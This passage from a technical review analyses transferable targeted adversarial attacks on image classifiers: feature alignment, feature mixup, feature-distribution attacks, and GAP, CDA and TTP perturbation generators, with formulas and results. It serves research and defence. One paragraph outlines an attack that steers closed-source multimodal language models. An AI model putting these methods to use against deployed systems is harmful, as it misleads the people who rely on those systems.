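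With the linear kernel, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the two average vectors, so only each channel's mean activation matters. With the polynomial kernel and $c = 0$, it compares the average of $s s^{\top}$ with the average of $t t^{\top}$. These products show which channels are active together in the same place.

The pairwise sums are slow to compute, because a 14 × 14 map has 196 positions and so 38,416 pairs in each sum. The cheaper Global-wise Alignment Attack uses only the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma$ of each channel:

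$$\mathcal{L}_G = \lVert \mu_S - \mu_T \rVert + \lVert \sigma_S - \sigma_T \rVert$$

Neither loss changes if the positions are shuffled, so using them assumes that a class depends on which features are present and not on where they are. This is reasonable in that a dog could be on the left or the right of the picture, but the losses also ignore how the dog's parts are arranged, except for whatever each vector records about its own patch.

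### Results of the alignment attacks

Gao and colleagues ran these attacks in the same tests as their rerun of the Activation Attack, with 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 0.07. The target photograph again came from a library of 20 per class, but each alignment attack picked the one with the largest value of its own loss. With random target classes, the targeted success rates were:

| Attack | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 → DenseNet-121 |
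|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack | 2.44% | 3.96% | 1.16% |
| Activation Attack | 1.78% | 1.96% | 0.38% |
| Global-wise | 4.22% | 3.92% | 0.72% |
| Pair-wise, linear | 4.40% | 3.10% | 0.34% |
| Pair-wise, Gaussian | 2.42% | 1.68% | 0.52% |
| Pair-wise, polynomial | 6.08% | 7.36% | 1.00% |

Ignoring position clearly helps, since the polynomial version more than triples the Activation Attack's success on the first two pairs. It improves less on the momentum attack, by at most 3.64 points and by 1.15 points on average across the twelve pairs. With VGG-19 as the source model, the momentum attack does slightly better on all three victims. The lead of up to 6.92 points over earlier attacks that Gao and colleagues report is measured against a blurred-gradient attack that scored 0.44%.

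Gao and colleagues motivate the loss with the fact that the discrepancy is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This is true of the Gaussian kernel, but the linear and polynomial losses are also zero when two different distributions have the same averages and co-activations. Yet the Gaussian kernel did worst of the three with DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 as source models. The polynomial kernel also did best with $c = 0$, which leaves the simpler averages out of the comparison. Matching the full distribution seems to matter less than matching which channels fire together, although a badly chosen width σ could also have hurt the Gaussian kernel's results.

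As with the Activation Attack, how far away the target class is makes a bigger difference than any of these choices. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, Gao and colleagues attacked toward labels at five different ranks of confidence:

| Rank of the target class | Momentum attack | Pair-wise, polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 52.8% | 38.0% |
| 10th | 23.6% | 21.1% |
| 100th | 5.2% | 11.2% |
| 500th | 0.9% | 5.1% |
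| 1000th | 0.2% | 1.7% |

Optimizing the network's output works better when the network already gives the target label some probability. Feature matching is more useful when the target is unrelated to the image, as a random target usually is and an attacker's choice may well be.

Gao and colleagues didn't compare their attacks with FDA. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the three versions of single-layer FDA had reached 18% to 31% with a slightly smaller budget and half the steps. The momentum attack scored almost the same in both sets of tests, so FDA's lead is probably real. If so, discarding position information fixes only part of the Activation Attack's problem, and the rest probably comes from copying the features of a single photograph.

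### Disturbing the features instead of matching them

Later work on attacks that need no training went back to the output layer and used the intermediate features differently. *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (Liang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why losses on one intermediate layer are hard to use for targeted attacks. Some of these losses identify and suppress the features that matter for the true label, which doesn't show how to reach a chosen label. The intermediate level attack needs a finished adversarial example to start from, and the Activation Attack depends on which target photograph the attacker picks.

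These points are fair for the methods named, most of which are untargeted, but they don't apply to FDA. Liang and colleagues leave FDA out because it needs a training dataset, and *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) also classes it as a resource-intensive attack. Practicality seems to have mattered at least as much as any failure of feature matching.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, found a further weakness in the intermediate level attack. It runs an ordinary attack, records the direction in which the features moved, and then pushes the features as far as possible along that direction. In their test on CIFAR-10, the final movement had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the intended direction, and even this small deviation made the attack weaker on the victim. Their alternative, which they formulate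 for untargeted attacks, keeps the output loss but shrinks the perturbation's effect at one layer by a factor γ (a different γ from FDA's):

$$\max_{\delta}\; J\!\left(g\!\left(h(x) + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\big(h(x+\delta) - h(x)\big)\right), y\right)$$

Here $h$ is the part of the surrogate up to that layer, $g$ is the rest, and $y$ is the true label. The perturbation succeeds only if it moves the features far enough that even a half or a tenth of that movement changes the output.

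Clean Feature Mixup applies a randomised version of this idea to targeted attacks. In *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023) were concerned that a perturbation may rely on a few features that happened to be found early in the optimisation, and that the victim model may be insensitive to them. Their attack works as follows.

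1. The attacker passes a batch of 20 unaltered pictures through the surrogate and stores their feature maps at the deeper layers.
2. At each later step, every one of these layers has a 10% chance of being switched on for mixing.
3. A switched-on layer blends the current feature map $f_i$ of picture $i$ with a stored clean map from a randomly chosen picture $s_i$ in the batch, using a separate random ratio $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 0.75 for each channel:

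$$f_i' = (1-\alpha_i) \odot f_i + \alpha_i \odot f^{c}_{s_i}$$

4. The attacker computes the output loss, which is the raw logit of the target class, and updates the pixels as usual. The whole attack takes 300 steps.

Blending in the stored map pulls the prediction toward the class of the picture the map came from, which is "viaduct" if the map is the viaduct's own and another class if it belongs to another picture. The perturbation has to produce "window screen" despite this pull, and Byun and colleagues argue that this makes it use a wider range of features. The loss contains no description of what window-screen features look like.

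Their ablation, which used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten hard victims, supports only part of that explanation. Interference inside the network clearly helps, but whether the features are clean makes little difference. The full method averaged 61.9%, compared with 59.2% when it blended in features of other pictures under attack instead of clean ones, and 55.7% when it used only the picture's own clean features. Admix, which mixes pictures at the pixel level, averaged 37.0%.

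Feature Tuning Mixup, the method of Liang and colleagues, adds interference that the attacker optimises. Each deeper layer gets a small learned disturbance $\Delta z$, and the attack solves

$$\min_{x^{adv}} \max_{\Delta z}\; J(x^{adv}, y_t;\, \Delta z)$$

so the pixels move toward the target class while the disturbances move the surrogate away from it. Here $J$ is again the logit loss. One backward pass gives both gradients, and the attack updates only about a tenth of the disturbances at each step, which keeps the extra cost low. A variant attacks two separately disturbed copies of the surrogate together.

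Both papers include the surrogate in their averages over convolutional networks. Without it, the results that Liang and colleagues report come to:

| Attack (logit loss, 300 steps) | ResNet-50 → nine convolutional networks | ResNet-50 → five transformers | Inception-v3 → nine convolutional networks | Seconds per picture (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing only | 44.0% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 1.23 |
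| Clean Feature Mixup | 72.0% | 21.8% | 32.9% | 1.39 |
| Feature Tuning Mixup | 75.1% | 26.7% | 36.7% | 1.54 |
| Feature Tuning Mixup, two copies | 77.4% | 29.8% | 46.2% | 2.92 |

Most of the gain comes from mixing itself, and the learned disturbances add a few points. The benefit is greatest when the surrogate is Inception-v3, which is known to be a poor one. Transfer to the plain vision transformer remains poor, with a success rate of 6.8% from ResNet-50 even with two copies.

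The attack fails when mixing disturbs the surrogate too much. When Liang and colleagues applied clean-feature mixing at every layer and every step, the surrogate classified only 3.8% of ordinary images correctly, and targeted success fell to nearly zero. The method needs a surrogate that still recognises a class such as window screens most of the time.

These numbers are far above FDA's, but the tests differ. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, Clean Feature Mixup reaches 90.3% and FDA(5)+xent 57.9%. The mixup attacks took 300 steps and randomly resized the picture at each one, while FDA took ten steps without resizing. Resizing with the logit loss reaches about 82% on this pair without manipulating features, so the momentum attack that FDA beat was a very weak baseline. Neither mixup paper tested FDA. Wang and colleagues now give iterative targeted attacks 300 steps, but nobody in this line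 of work has reported FDA's results with that many.

Explicit feature matching has returned in a targeted attack on multimodal language models, which take in pictures and answer in text. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) matches a whole-picture feature by cosine similarity and clusters of patch features by optimal transport, which pairs up two sets with the least total mismatch. Like the alignment losses of Gao and colleagues, this compares sets of local features without requiring them to be in the same place. The attack uses several image encoders as surrogates and adjusts how much each one counts according to how quickly it converges.

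## At which depth target-class features are shared between networks

The feature distribution attack transfers best from one particular layer of each surrogate. Inkawhich and colleagues posit that features change from task-specific to model-specific at that layer. They think the layers up to that depth build features that the data and the task require, so any network trained on ImageNet needs roughly the same ones. By then the features can distinguish a class such as window screens from others, and the remaining layers reprocess them to suit the way that particular network produces its final scores. On this account, attacks do worse on earlier layers, where the features don't yet separate the classes clearly, and on later layers, where the features are peculiar to the surrogate.

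The "middle" layers in this account are fairly late, roughly three-quarters of the way through each network. The best layer comes after 42 of the 58 layers in DenseNet-121's dense blocks, after 12 of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, and at the 14th of VGG-19's 19 layers, although the three counts use different kinds of layer.

### Two earlier findings behind the hypothesis

Inkawhich and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a possible extension of two earlier studies. In the older one, *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues split ImageNet's classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each. They then copied the first one to seven layers of network A, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify B. With one or two copied layers, the new network was about as accurate as one trained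 on B from the start. Accuracy fell slightly with three copied layers and more with four to seven.

As a control, they copied layers from network B and retrained the rest on B again. Accuracy still fell when they split the network in the middle, most of all after layers four and five. Neighbouring layers had evidently adapted to each other during training in a way that new layers could not relearn. This effect explains most of the loss in transfer from A to B at layers three to five. At layers six and seven, most of the loss comes from features that have specialised in A's classes.

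The FDA hypothesis concerns a different kind of specialisation. The late layers in this experiment are specific to a set of classes, whereas in an ordinary transfer attack the surrogate and the victim share the same classes. The experiment doesn't show that late layers are specific to one network. The mutual adaptation of layers is closer to network-specific specialisation because it arises within one training run, but it was worst in the middle of the network.

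The other study, *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), compared networks directly. It trained four copies of one architecture that differed only in their random starting weights, then paired each channel in one copy with the channel in another whose activations correlated with it best. Some pairs matched almost perfectly, while others correlated at only about 0.3. Of the five convolutional layers, the first matched best and the fourth worst. *SVCCA* (2017) later compared two copies of a small CIFAR-10 network and also found the first and last layers similar and the middle layers different.

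Neither study suggests that middle layers are the most alike across networks. The hypothesis can still hold, because it only requires the best layer to be the deepest one that is similar enough. If similarity falls with depth while class information rises, transfer should peak somewhere in between. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (2018) had already proposed part of this for untargeted attacks, namely that networks share low-level features up to a specific layer and diverge after it.

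### The best layer belongs to the surrogate

For a given surrogate, the same layer worked best against every victim, and the curve of success against depth kept its shape. Inkawhich and colleagues had seen the same pattern a year earlier with the Activation Attack on CIFAR-10. If the peak depended on how well a surrogate layer matched some layer of the victim, it should have moved when the victim changed.

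This is useful to an attacker, but it is weak evidence for the hypothesis. A peak caused by a quirk of the surrogate, such as a layer whose gradients happen to suit a ten-step attack, would also stay at the same layer when the victim changed. These sweeps also tested each surrogate against only two victims, and all the victims were convolutional networks.

The peak moved in the follow-up by Inkawhich and colleagues, which used smaller auxiliary classifiers. The best DenseNet-121 layer was six layers earlier than in the first FDA paper, although the original layer was again among the candidates. That search used only 200 photographs, so the difference could be noise, or the curve could be nearly flat around those layers. If neither is true, the location of the peak depends partly on the classifier used to find it.

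The best layer also moved, from the 12th block to the 14th, when the group trained ResNet-50 on 15 broad classes instead of 1,000 narrow ones. One might have expected the opposite, since telling birds from boats should take fewer layers than telling a junco from a bulbul. Perhaps grouping several species under one label takes extra processing, but the hypothesis didn't predict either direction.

### Looking inside the victim

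The auxiliary classifiers also allow a more direct test. The group trained them on the victims' layers as well as the surrogates', and could therefore check whether a perturbation made the victim's own features look like the target class. They call the change in target-class probability at layer $l$ the disruption:

$$\text{disruption}_l = p_l(y_t \mid x+\delta) - p_l(y_t \mid x)$$

If the classifier on a victim's layer gives the viaduct picture a 2% chance of being a window screen before the attack and 82% after it, the disruption at that layer is 80 percentage points.

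Attacks from the earliest layers disrupted the early layers most, and the disruption faded in later layers. These attacks caused many errors, so later layers amplified the change, but not toward the chosen class. The momentum attack, which uses only the output, caused its largest disruption in the surrogate's last layers but did not necessarily disrupt the victim's last layers. Attacks from the best layer caused high disruption throughout both networks. The largest average disruption in any victim layer was about 80% when the surrogate was DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50, and about 40% when it was VGG-19.

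This is probably the paper's best evidence for shared class features, because the classifier that detects the window screen was trained only on the victim's own feature maps. When the victim outputs the target class, its last layers would be expected to resemble that class, but its middle layers would not necessarily be disrupted. The low figure for VGG-19 mostly reflects that it is a poor surrogate.

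The follow-up paper repeated the measurement with 5,000 attacked pictures from each method, and the division between shared and model-specific layers looks less clear in its results. Single-layer FDA disrupted the surrogate's middle layers considerably more than the victim's, including layers the attack had not used. So part of the attack's effect at the supposedly shared depth is specific to the surrogate. Disruption also dropped sharply in the last few layers of both networks. Because the drop occurs in the surrogate too, differences between the networks can't explain it.

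### Agreement with the output, and separability

The group also asked how closely the auxiliary classifiers at each depth agree with the surrogate's final output. For 500 pictures from the ten modelled classes, they collected the ten auxiliary scores $a_l(x)$ and the surrogate's logits for the same ten classes, $z(x)$, and turned each list into probabilities. The discrepancy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

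$$\text{discrepancy}_l = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(a_l(x)) \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(z(x))\big)$$

Agreement with the network's output was low for classifiers at early layers, began to rise sharply just after the best attack layer in each network, and was high at late layers. Inkawhich and colleagues infer that classifiers beyond the best attack layer begin to overfit the architecture, while features at that layer still depend mostly on the data and the task.

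The timing is suggestive, but agreement with the surrogate's output is a doubtful measure of how specific the features are to the surrogate. The auxiliary classifiers and the surrogate learned the same ten classes from the same photographs, so they should agree more as the features improve. A late classifier might agree just as well with the output of DenseNet-121 as with that of ResNet-50. If so, the rise in agreement would reflect better class information, which ought to help transfer. The group could have tested this by comparing the auxiliary classifiers with a victim's output, but they compared them only with the surrogate's.

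Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's score, showed a similar pattern for a few DenseNet-121 examples. Classifiers in early layers responded to large areas all over the photograph. Around the best layers, the highlighted areas shrank to specific regions that were also important at the final layer.

Finally, the group measured how well each network separates the classes. They perturbed a picture with FDA in steps of 0.00005 of the pixel range, about 1,250 of which would use up the usual budget, and counted the steps until the auxiliary classifier was more than 99.9% confident. A layer's separability is the average number of steps to reach that confidence in another class minus the average number to reach it in the picture's own class.

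DenseNet-121 generally had the most separable features and VGG-19 by far the least, which matches their order as surrogates. By this measure, there was some separation even near the input. Low separability seems a plausible explanation of why VGG-19 fails, and it agrees with the measurements by Gao and colleagues. But the comparison covers only three networks, and the number of steps depends on how steeply each classifier's score rises as well as on how far apart the classes are.

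### Training on different images and different classes

If the features in the best layers come from the data and the task, they should still transfer to some extent when the victim was trained on different photographs. The follow-up paper tested this with small subsets of ImageNet. Subsets A and B have 15 broad classes each and share ten of them, including "bird", "dog" and "boat", but the shared classes consist of different ImageNet classes in each subset. A's birds include juncos and magpies, and B's include robins and chickadees, so no training photograph appears in both. Subset C has 20 broad classes.

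The surrogate was always a ResNet-50 and the victim always a DenseNet-121, trained on the data shown. Each cell is a targeted success rate.

| Surrogate's data → victim's data | Momentum attack | FDA(5) | FDA(5)+xent |
|---|---|---|---|
| B → B (same images) | 21.4% | 75.4% | 78.5% |
| A → B (no shared images) | 11.7% | 61.9% | 63.1% |
| Full ImageNet → B | 3.3% | 45.5% | 36.3% |
| A → full ImageNet | 0.9% | 12.2% | 12.6% |
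| C → full ImageNet | 2.7% | 22.4% | 23.9% |

When the training photographs were changed, the momentum attack lost almost half of its success and FDA(5)+xent lost only a fifth. With so few labels, some attacks will hit the target label by luck, but not many. The strongest attack made the victim model misclassify 77% of pictures, and if those errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong labels, about 5.5% of pictures would have received the target label.

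This supports the idea that the shared features come from the kind of data and not from particular images. However, the two subsets are similar. Both come from ImageNet, and the ResNet-50 trained on A correctly labelled 81% of B's test images from the shared classes. The attack would probably not have worked on classes that the surrogate didn't recognise in the victim's data.

The next two tests also change the label sets. An attacker with a 1,000-class surrogate and a 15-class victim targets a narrow class, such as "robin", to get the label "bird". This worked on 45.5% of pictures. In the other direction, with a 15-class surrogate and a 1,000-class victim, the attack reached only about 12%. A network trained on narrow classes presumably has most of the features that define the broad ones, whereas a network trained only on "spider" gains little from learning to distinguish kinds of spider.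 The scoring was also strict, since a picture aimed at "dog" counted only if the victim chose one of the five dog breeds in the surrogate's subset, out of more than 150 in ImageNet.

Subset C did about twice as well as A against the full network. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to C's size, but its composition also differs. C's broad classes mostly consist of neighbours in ImageNet's class list, such as five consecutive dog breeds, while A's dogs are scattered across the list. Features of closely related classes may be easier to target.

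Results with the output term suggest that the late layers are at least partly specific to the label set, as in the experiment by Yosinski and colleagues, and less specific to the network than the hypothesis implies. When both networks had the same labels, adding the term to single-layer FDA roughly doubled success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. It shouldn't have helped so much if ResNet-50's last layer were mainly specific to that network. With a 1,000-class surrogate and a 15-class victim, adding the term lowered success by 9 points. The group did not retune the attack for the smaller victim, so a different weight on the term might have prevented the drop.

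The later study *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap* uses source and victim models with no classes in common. In every setting it tested, attackers could still reliably make the victim predict a variety of its classes, and attacks on intermediate features again appeared stronger than attacks on the output. This would be expected if networks share features smaller than classes, such as textures or shapes that several classes use.

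### Images built from noise

The tests so far all start from a photograph, and some photographs are easier to push toward a given class than others. Inkawhich and colleagues removed this influence by starting from random noise and optimising it toward a random target class for 200 steps, with no limit on the size of the change. For 4,000 such images built on ResNet-50, the targeted success rates were:

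| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 10.1% | 6.1% |
| FDA(1)+xent | 46.9% | 30.6% |
| FDA(4)+xent | 65.8% | 48.1% |

Both methods start from noise, so they have no original image content to overcome, and any difference between them must come from the content they add. The output-only baseline is an ordinary iterative attack without momentum, because momentum made these images worse. When images were optimised toward "window screen" on ResNet-50 with an unlimited perturbation budget, DenseNet-121 assigned that class to most of the images whose features matched it at four depths, but not to most of the images from the output-only baseline.

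A third of the best images still failed on DenseNet-121, and about half failed on VGG-16. Because no perturbation budget limited the images, these failures suggest that an image can match a class on one network but lack something another network uses to recognize that class. The baseline is also weak, since it presumably used the cross-entropy loss instead of the raw logit.

### Other explanations for the peak

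All the evidence on depth is correlational. The group measured disruption, agreement and separability, which change around the best layer or differ between good and bad surrogates. Nobody manipulated the supposed cause directly, for instance by training two networks to share features up to a chosen layer and checking whether the best layer changed with it.

The peak could also come from the optimisation. An early auxiliary classifier has to do most of the recognition with a very small network, so its gradients may point in poor directions even if the features below it are widely shared. The attack also had only ten steps, and the best layer for a short run may not be the best over 300. For the intermediate level attack, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) attributes the differences between layers to the angle between the starting perturbation's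 direction and the one that would transfer best, and to how nearly linear the network's decision boundary is. The angle depends on what networks have in common, but the linearity depends only on the surrogate. A surrogate layer could therefore be the best one to attack for reasons that have little to do with where class concepts form.

Direct measures of similarity between networks have improved since 2020, and they give the hypothesis mixed support. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared ResNets and VGGs by three methods. The loosest allows any linear map from one network's features to another's, the next allows only rotations and reflections, and the strictest only pairs up individual channels. Between copies of one architecture, all three showed that alignment was strongest in the earliest layers and declined gradually with depth,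 though the deeper layers still scored above 0.5. The trend also held between different architectures.

A gradual decline fits the idea that transfer peaks where falling similarity meets rising class information. It fits less well with a transition point after which features become model-specific, since nothing in the trend suggests a sudden drop at three-quarters depth. Kapoor and colleagues also found that nearly all the alignment appears within the first epoch, long before accuracy levels off. They attribute it more to image statistics and architecture than to the final solution of the task. If they are right, "data-specific" describes the shared features better than "task-specific".

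Another of their results may help explain why late layers make poor targets. When they tested the networks on 17 sets of unusual images, the early layers stayed closely aligned across networks, while the deeper ones diverged in proportion to how unusual the images were. Adversarial images are unusual in a different way, but two networks' late layers might likewise represent real window screens similarly and diverge on an image that an attack has pushed toward that class. Kapoor and colleagues did not test adversarial images, so this remains a guess.

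Neither this work nor the FDA sweeps covered transformers. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (2024) comes closest to a layer analysis of them, with a sweep over the layers of four convolutional networks and four transformers. Its attack worked best at the first layer of all four convolutional surrogates and at block 5 of ViT-B/16, though the ViT-B/16 results varied little with depth. But the attack adds random noise to a layer's features and does not steer them toward a class, so its best layer is weak evidence of where classes become recognisable.

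Nobody seems to have repeated the FDA analysis on transformers in 2025 or 2026, though there is some reason to expect a different result. A survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), describes a comparison of convolutional networks with vision transformers in which the early layers differed and the later ones converged. That comparison used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the same pairs of pictures are similar in both networks. *Dogs aren't Cars* warns that when the pictures span many categories, CKA mostly measures agreement about the categories and gives little information about individual pictures. However, agreement about categories may be what matters for a targeted attack.

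If convolutional networks and vision transformers share features mainly in their later layers, the best layer of ResNet-50 for attacking a vision transformer should be deeper than the best one for attacking DenseNet-121. The rule that the best layer doesn't depend on the victim would then hold only among convolutional networks. Running single-layer FDA from each depth of ResNet-50 against a ViT would test this. The success rates might be too low to show a clear peak, since even the improved output-layer attack in *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reached the target class on only 1.0% to 7.7% of pictures across three transformer victims.

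## Training a network to produce perturbations for one target class

Feature distribution attacks train their auxiliary classifiers in advance but still optimise the perturbation for each image separately. A perturbation generator does all the optimisation during training. Gu and colleagues call the early generators unconditional because the target class is not an input. Training fixes the class in the weights, so a generator trained for "window screen" can't produce perturbations for any other class.

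### The training loop

The generator $G_\theta$ usually has a design borrowed from style transfer, which repaints a photograph in an artist's style. It shrinks the image, processes it in a series of residual blocks and enlarges it to the original size. Its weights $\theta$ start out random, and each training step goes as follows.

1. The attacker draws a batch of ordinary pictures $x$, which need no labels.
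2. The generator takes in each picture and outputs an array of the same size. Depending on the method, this array is either a perturbation or a complete new picture.
3. A projection $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ brings every pixel value of the result to within ε of the original.
4. The surrogate $f$ classifies the projected picture, and the attacker computes a loss that falls as the output moves toward the target class.
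5. The attacker runs the whole chain backwards, through the surrogate and the projection into the generator, and changes only $\theta$.

In one line, training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ J\big( f(\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}(G_\theta(x))),\, y_t \big) \Big]$$

The generator uses the same weights for every picture, so a change to them that helps with the photograph of the viaduct but hurts with most other pictures won't last.

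The surrogate has to stay frozen during training. Otherwise the loss could fall because the surrogate got worse at classifying images, rather than because the generator improved. This differs from a generative adversarial network (GAN), where two networks train against each other, although several papers borrow the GAN term "discriminator" for the surrogate. Once training ends, the attacker needs only the generator.

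### GAP

*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method known as GAP. An earlier network by Baluja and Fischer also learned to perturb images but, as Poursaeed and colleagues point out, it had no fixed limit on the size of the change. GAP's generator outputs a perturbation, which is then scaled down by a single factor so that its largest value fits the budget ε. If the largest value is 64 and ε is 16, every value is divided by 4.

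The targeted loss is the logarithm of the cross-entropy:

$$J_{GAP} = \log\big(-\log p_t\big)$$

The extra logarithm changes which pictures the generator learns from. Plain cross-entropy saturates here as it does in FDA, so a picture that already gets a 99% probability of "window screen" has a slope of only 0.01 with respect to the target logit. With the extra logarithm, the slope becomes $(1-p_t)/(-\log p_t)$, which is about 0.99 for the same picture and only about 0.14 for a picture at 0.1%. The generator therefore keeps learning from pictures that have already reached the target class, at least if the logarithm is taken separately for each picture, as the formula is written. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) restates GAP's loss without the outer logarithm, which would remove this property.

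GAP's perturbations made Inception-v3, the surrogate itself, predict the target class on 89.1% of pictures at ε = 10, averaged over ten random classes. When the generator received a fixed noise pattern instead of the picture, it produced a universal perturbation, and success fell to 52.0%. Adapting the perturbation to the picture evidently matters a lot, even on the surrogate. Producing one perturbation took 0.28 milliseconds. Adding a GAN-style loss to the one above made the results worse.

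Poursaeed and colleagues tested transfer only with untargeted universal perturbations, and the results depended heavily on the pair of networks. A perturbation trained on VGG-16 changed VGG-19's label on 89.6% of pictures, while one trained on ResNet-152 changed VGG-16's label on 31.9%.

### CDA

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) introduced a generator that later papers call CDA or CD-AP. The paper uses the same type of generator as GAP but a different projection and loss.

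CDA's generator outputs a complete picture, and the projection clips each pixel value separately:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(\min(x+\varepsilon,\; \max(G_\theta(x),\, x-\varepsilon))\big)$$

Suppose the generator's output differs from the original by 4, −8 and 64 at three pixel values. To fit a budget of 16, GAP's scaling would turn these into 1, −2 and 16, while clipping would give 4, −8 and 16. Clipping uses much more of the budget because one extreme value doesn't shrink the others. But a clipped value passes no gradient back, because changing the output slightly there wouldn't change the image.

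The new loss is the relativistic cross-entropy, which compares the surrogate's logits for the perturbed picture, $z'$, with its logits for the clean one, $z$. For an untargeted attack the generator maximises

$$-\log \frac{e^{z'_y - z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z'_k - z_k}}$$

where $y$ is the true class. The advantage is easiest to see early in training, when the perturbation has little effect. If the surrogate is 99% sure that a picture shows a viaduct, plain cross-entropy has a slope of only 0.01 with respect to the viaduct logit, so the generator learns almost nothing from that picture. In the relativistic loss all the differences are near zero, the softmax spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes, and the slope is 0.999. In one test, a generator trained on paintings with ResNet-152 as the surrogate changed DenseNet-121's label on 75.2% of pictures with the relativistic loss and on 66.5%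 with the plain one.

This argument doesn't carry over to targeted attacks. The surrogate gives the viaduct picture a probability near zero of being a window screen, so plain cross-entropy toward that class already has a slope close to 1. The targeted loss given for CDA isn't relativistic anyway:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'), y_t\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big)$$

The second term depends only on the clean image and the frozen surrogate, so it is constant and gives the generator no gradient. The remaining term is GAP's loss without the outer logarithm. The results in the original CDA paper are all untargeted too, so evidence on how well either generator transfers to a chosen class has to come from other work.

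### Imitating the outputs of real photographs

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) provide that evidence in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, where they reran GAP and CDA as baselines for their own generator, TTP. They argue that a loss based on the label teaches the generator about the surrogate's class boundaries, which vary from network to network. TTP replaces the label with photographs of the target class. Each training batch pairs ordinary pictures with an equal number of real window-screen photographs. The generator learns to perturb each ordinary picture so that the surrogate's output for it matches the output for the paired window-screen photograph.

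Let $p$ be the surrogate's softmax output for the perturbed picture and $q$ its output for the real photograph. The loss adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, because each direction alone treats the two outputs differently:

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\,\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

and the attacker averages this over the pairs in the batch. Every term of the last sum is zero or positive.

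Imagine a surrogate with only three classes, window screen, window shade and viaduct, and suppose that a real window-screen photograph gets $q = (0.80, 0.15, 0.05)$. Early in training the perturbed viaduct might get $p = (0.10, 0.10, 0.80)$. The three terms are

$$(0.10-0.80)\log\tfrac{0.10}{0.80} = 1.46, \quad (0.10-0.15)\log\tfrac{0.10}{0.15} = 0.02, \quad (0.80-0.05)\log\tfrac{0.80}{0.05} = 2.08$$

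and the loss is 3.56. The largest part comes from the viaduct's own class, so the generator gets a strong signal to remove the evidence of a viaduct as well as to add a window screen. Here is how the loss compares with cross-entropy toward "window screen" as the output changes:

| Output for the perturbed picture (screen, shade, viaduct) | Cross-entropy | Symmetric KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 2.30 | 3.56 |
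| 0.80, 0.02, 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Cross-entropy is the same for the second and third rows because it depends only on the probability of the window screen. The symmetric loss is lower for the third, where the remaining probability is mostly on the window shade, as it is for a real window screen. It also penalises the last row, where the network is more certain than it would be for a real photograph. Cross-entropy is lowest for the last row, but an attack that produces an output like that may be starting to exploit the peculiarities of one network.

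The two losses are nonetheless closely related. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ equals $-\sum_j q_j \log p_j$ plus a quantity the generator can't affect, so minimizing it amounts to minimizing cross-entropy with the label "100% window screen" replaced by the output for a real photograph.

When the surrogate is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, TTP's loss compares its 1,000 logits after softmax, although Naseer and colleagues describe this as matching distributions in the surrogate's latent space. TTP then acts on the same final layer as GAP and CDA and, unlike FDA, doesn't match any intermediate layer. Its perturbations depend on the surrogate's class boundaries as much as theirs do, so the objection to label-based losses applies to TTP in part. TTP differs from GAP and CDA in the surrogate output that its generator aims for.

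Each $p$ and $q$ is a distribution over classes for one picture, so the loss compares pictures pair by pair, not one population of pictures with another. Since the pairs are random, a viaduct picture is paired with a different window screen each time it comes up. The generator cannot copy any one of them and has to produce an output that fits window screens in general. FDA addresses the Activation Attack's reliance on a single photograph in much the same way, but this loss works at the output layer.

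### Smoothing, the augmented copy and the neighbourhood loss

TTP has three further parts. One is a small change to CDA's projection, which blurs the generator's output before clipping it:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(\min(x+\varepsilon,\; \max(W * G_\theta(x),\, x-\varepsilon))\big)$$

Here $W$ is a fixed 3 × 3 Gaussian filter that removes fine, pixel-to-pixel patterns. Clipping comes after the filter, so the result stays within the budget. CDA used the same kind of filter optionally, and it helped against adversarially trained victims but slightly weakened the attack on ordinary ones. In TTP the filter is part of training, so the generator can learn patterns that survive the blurring.

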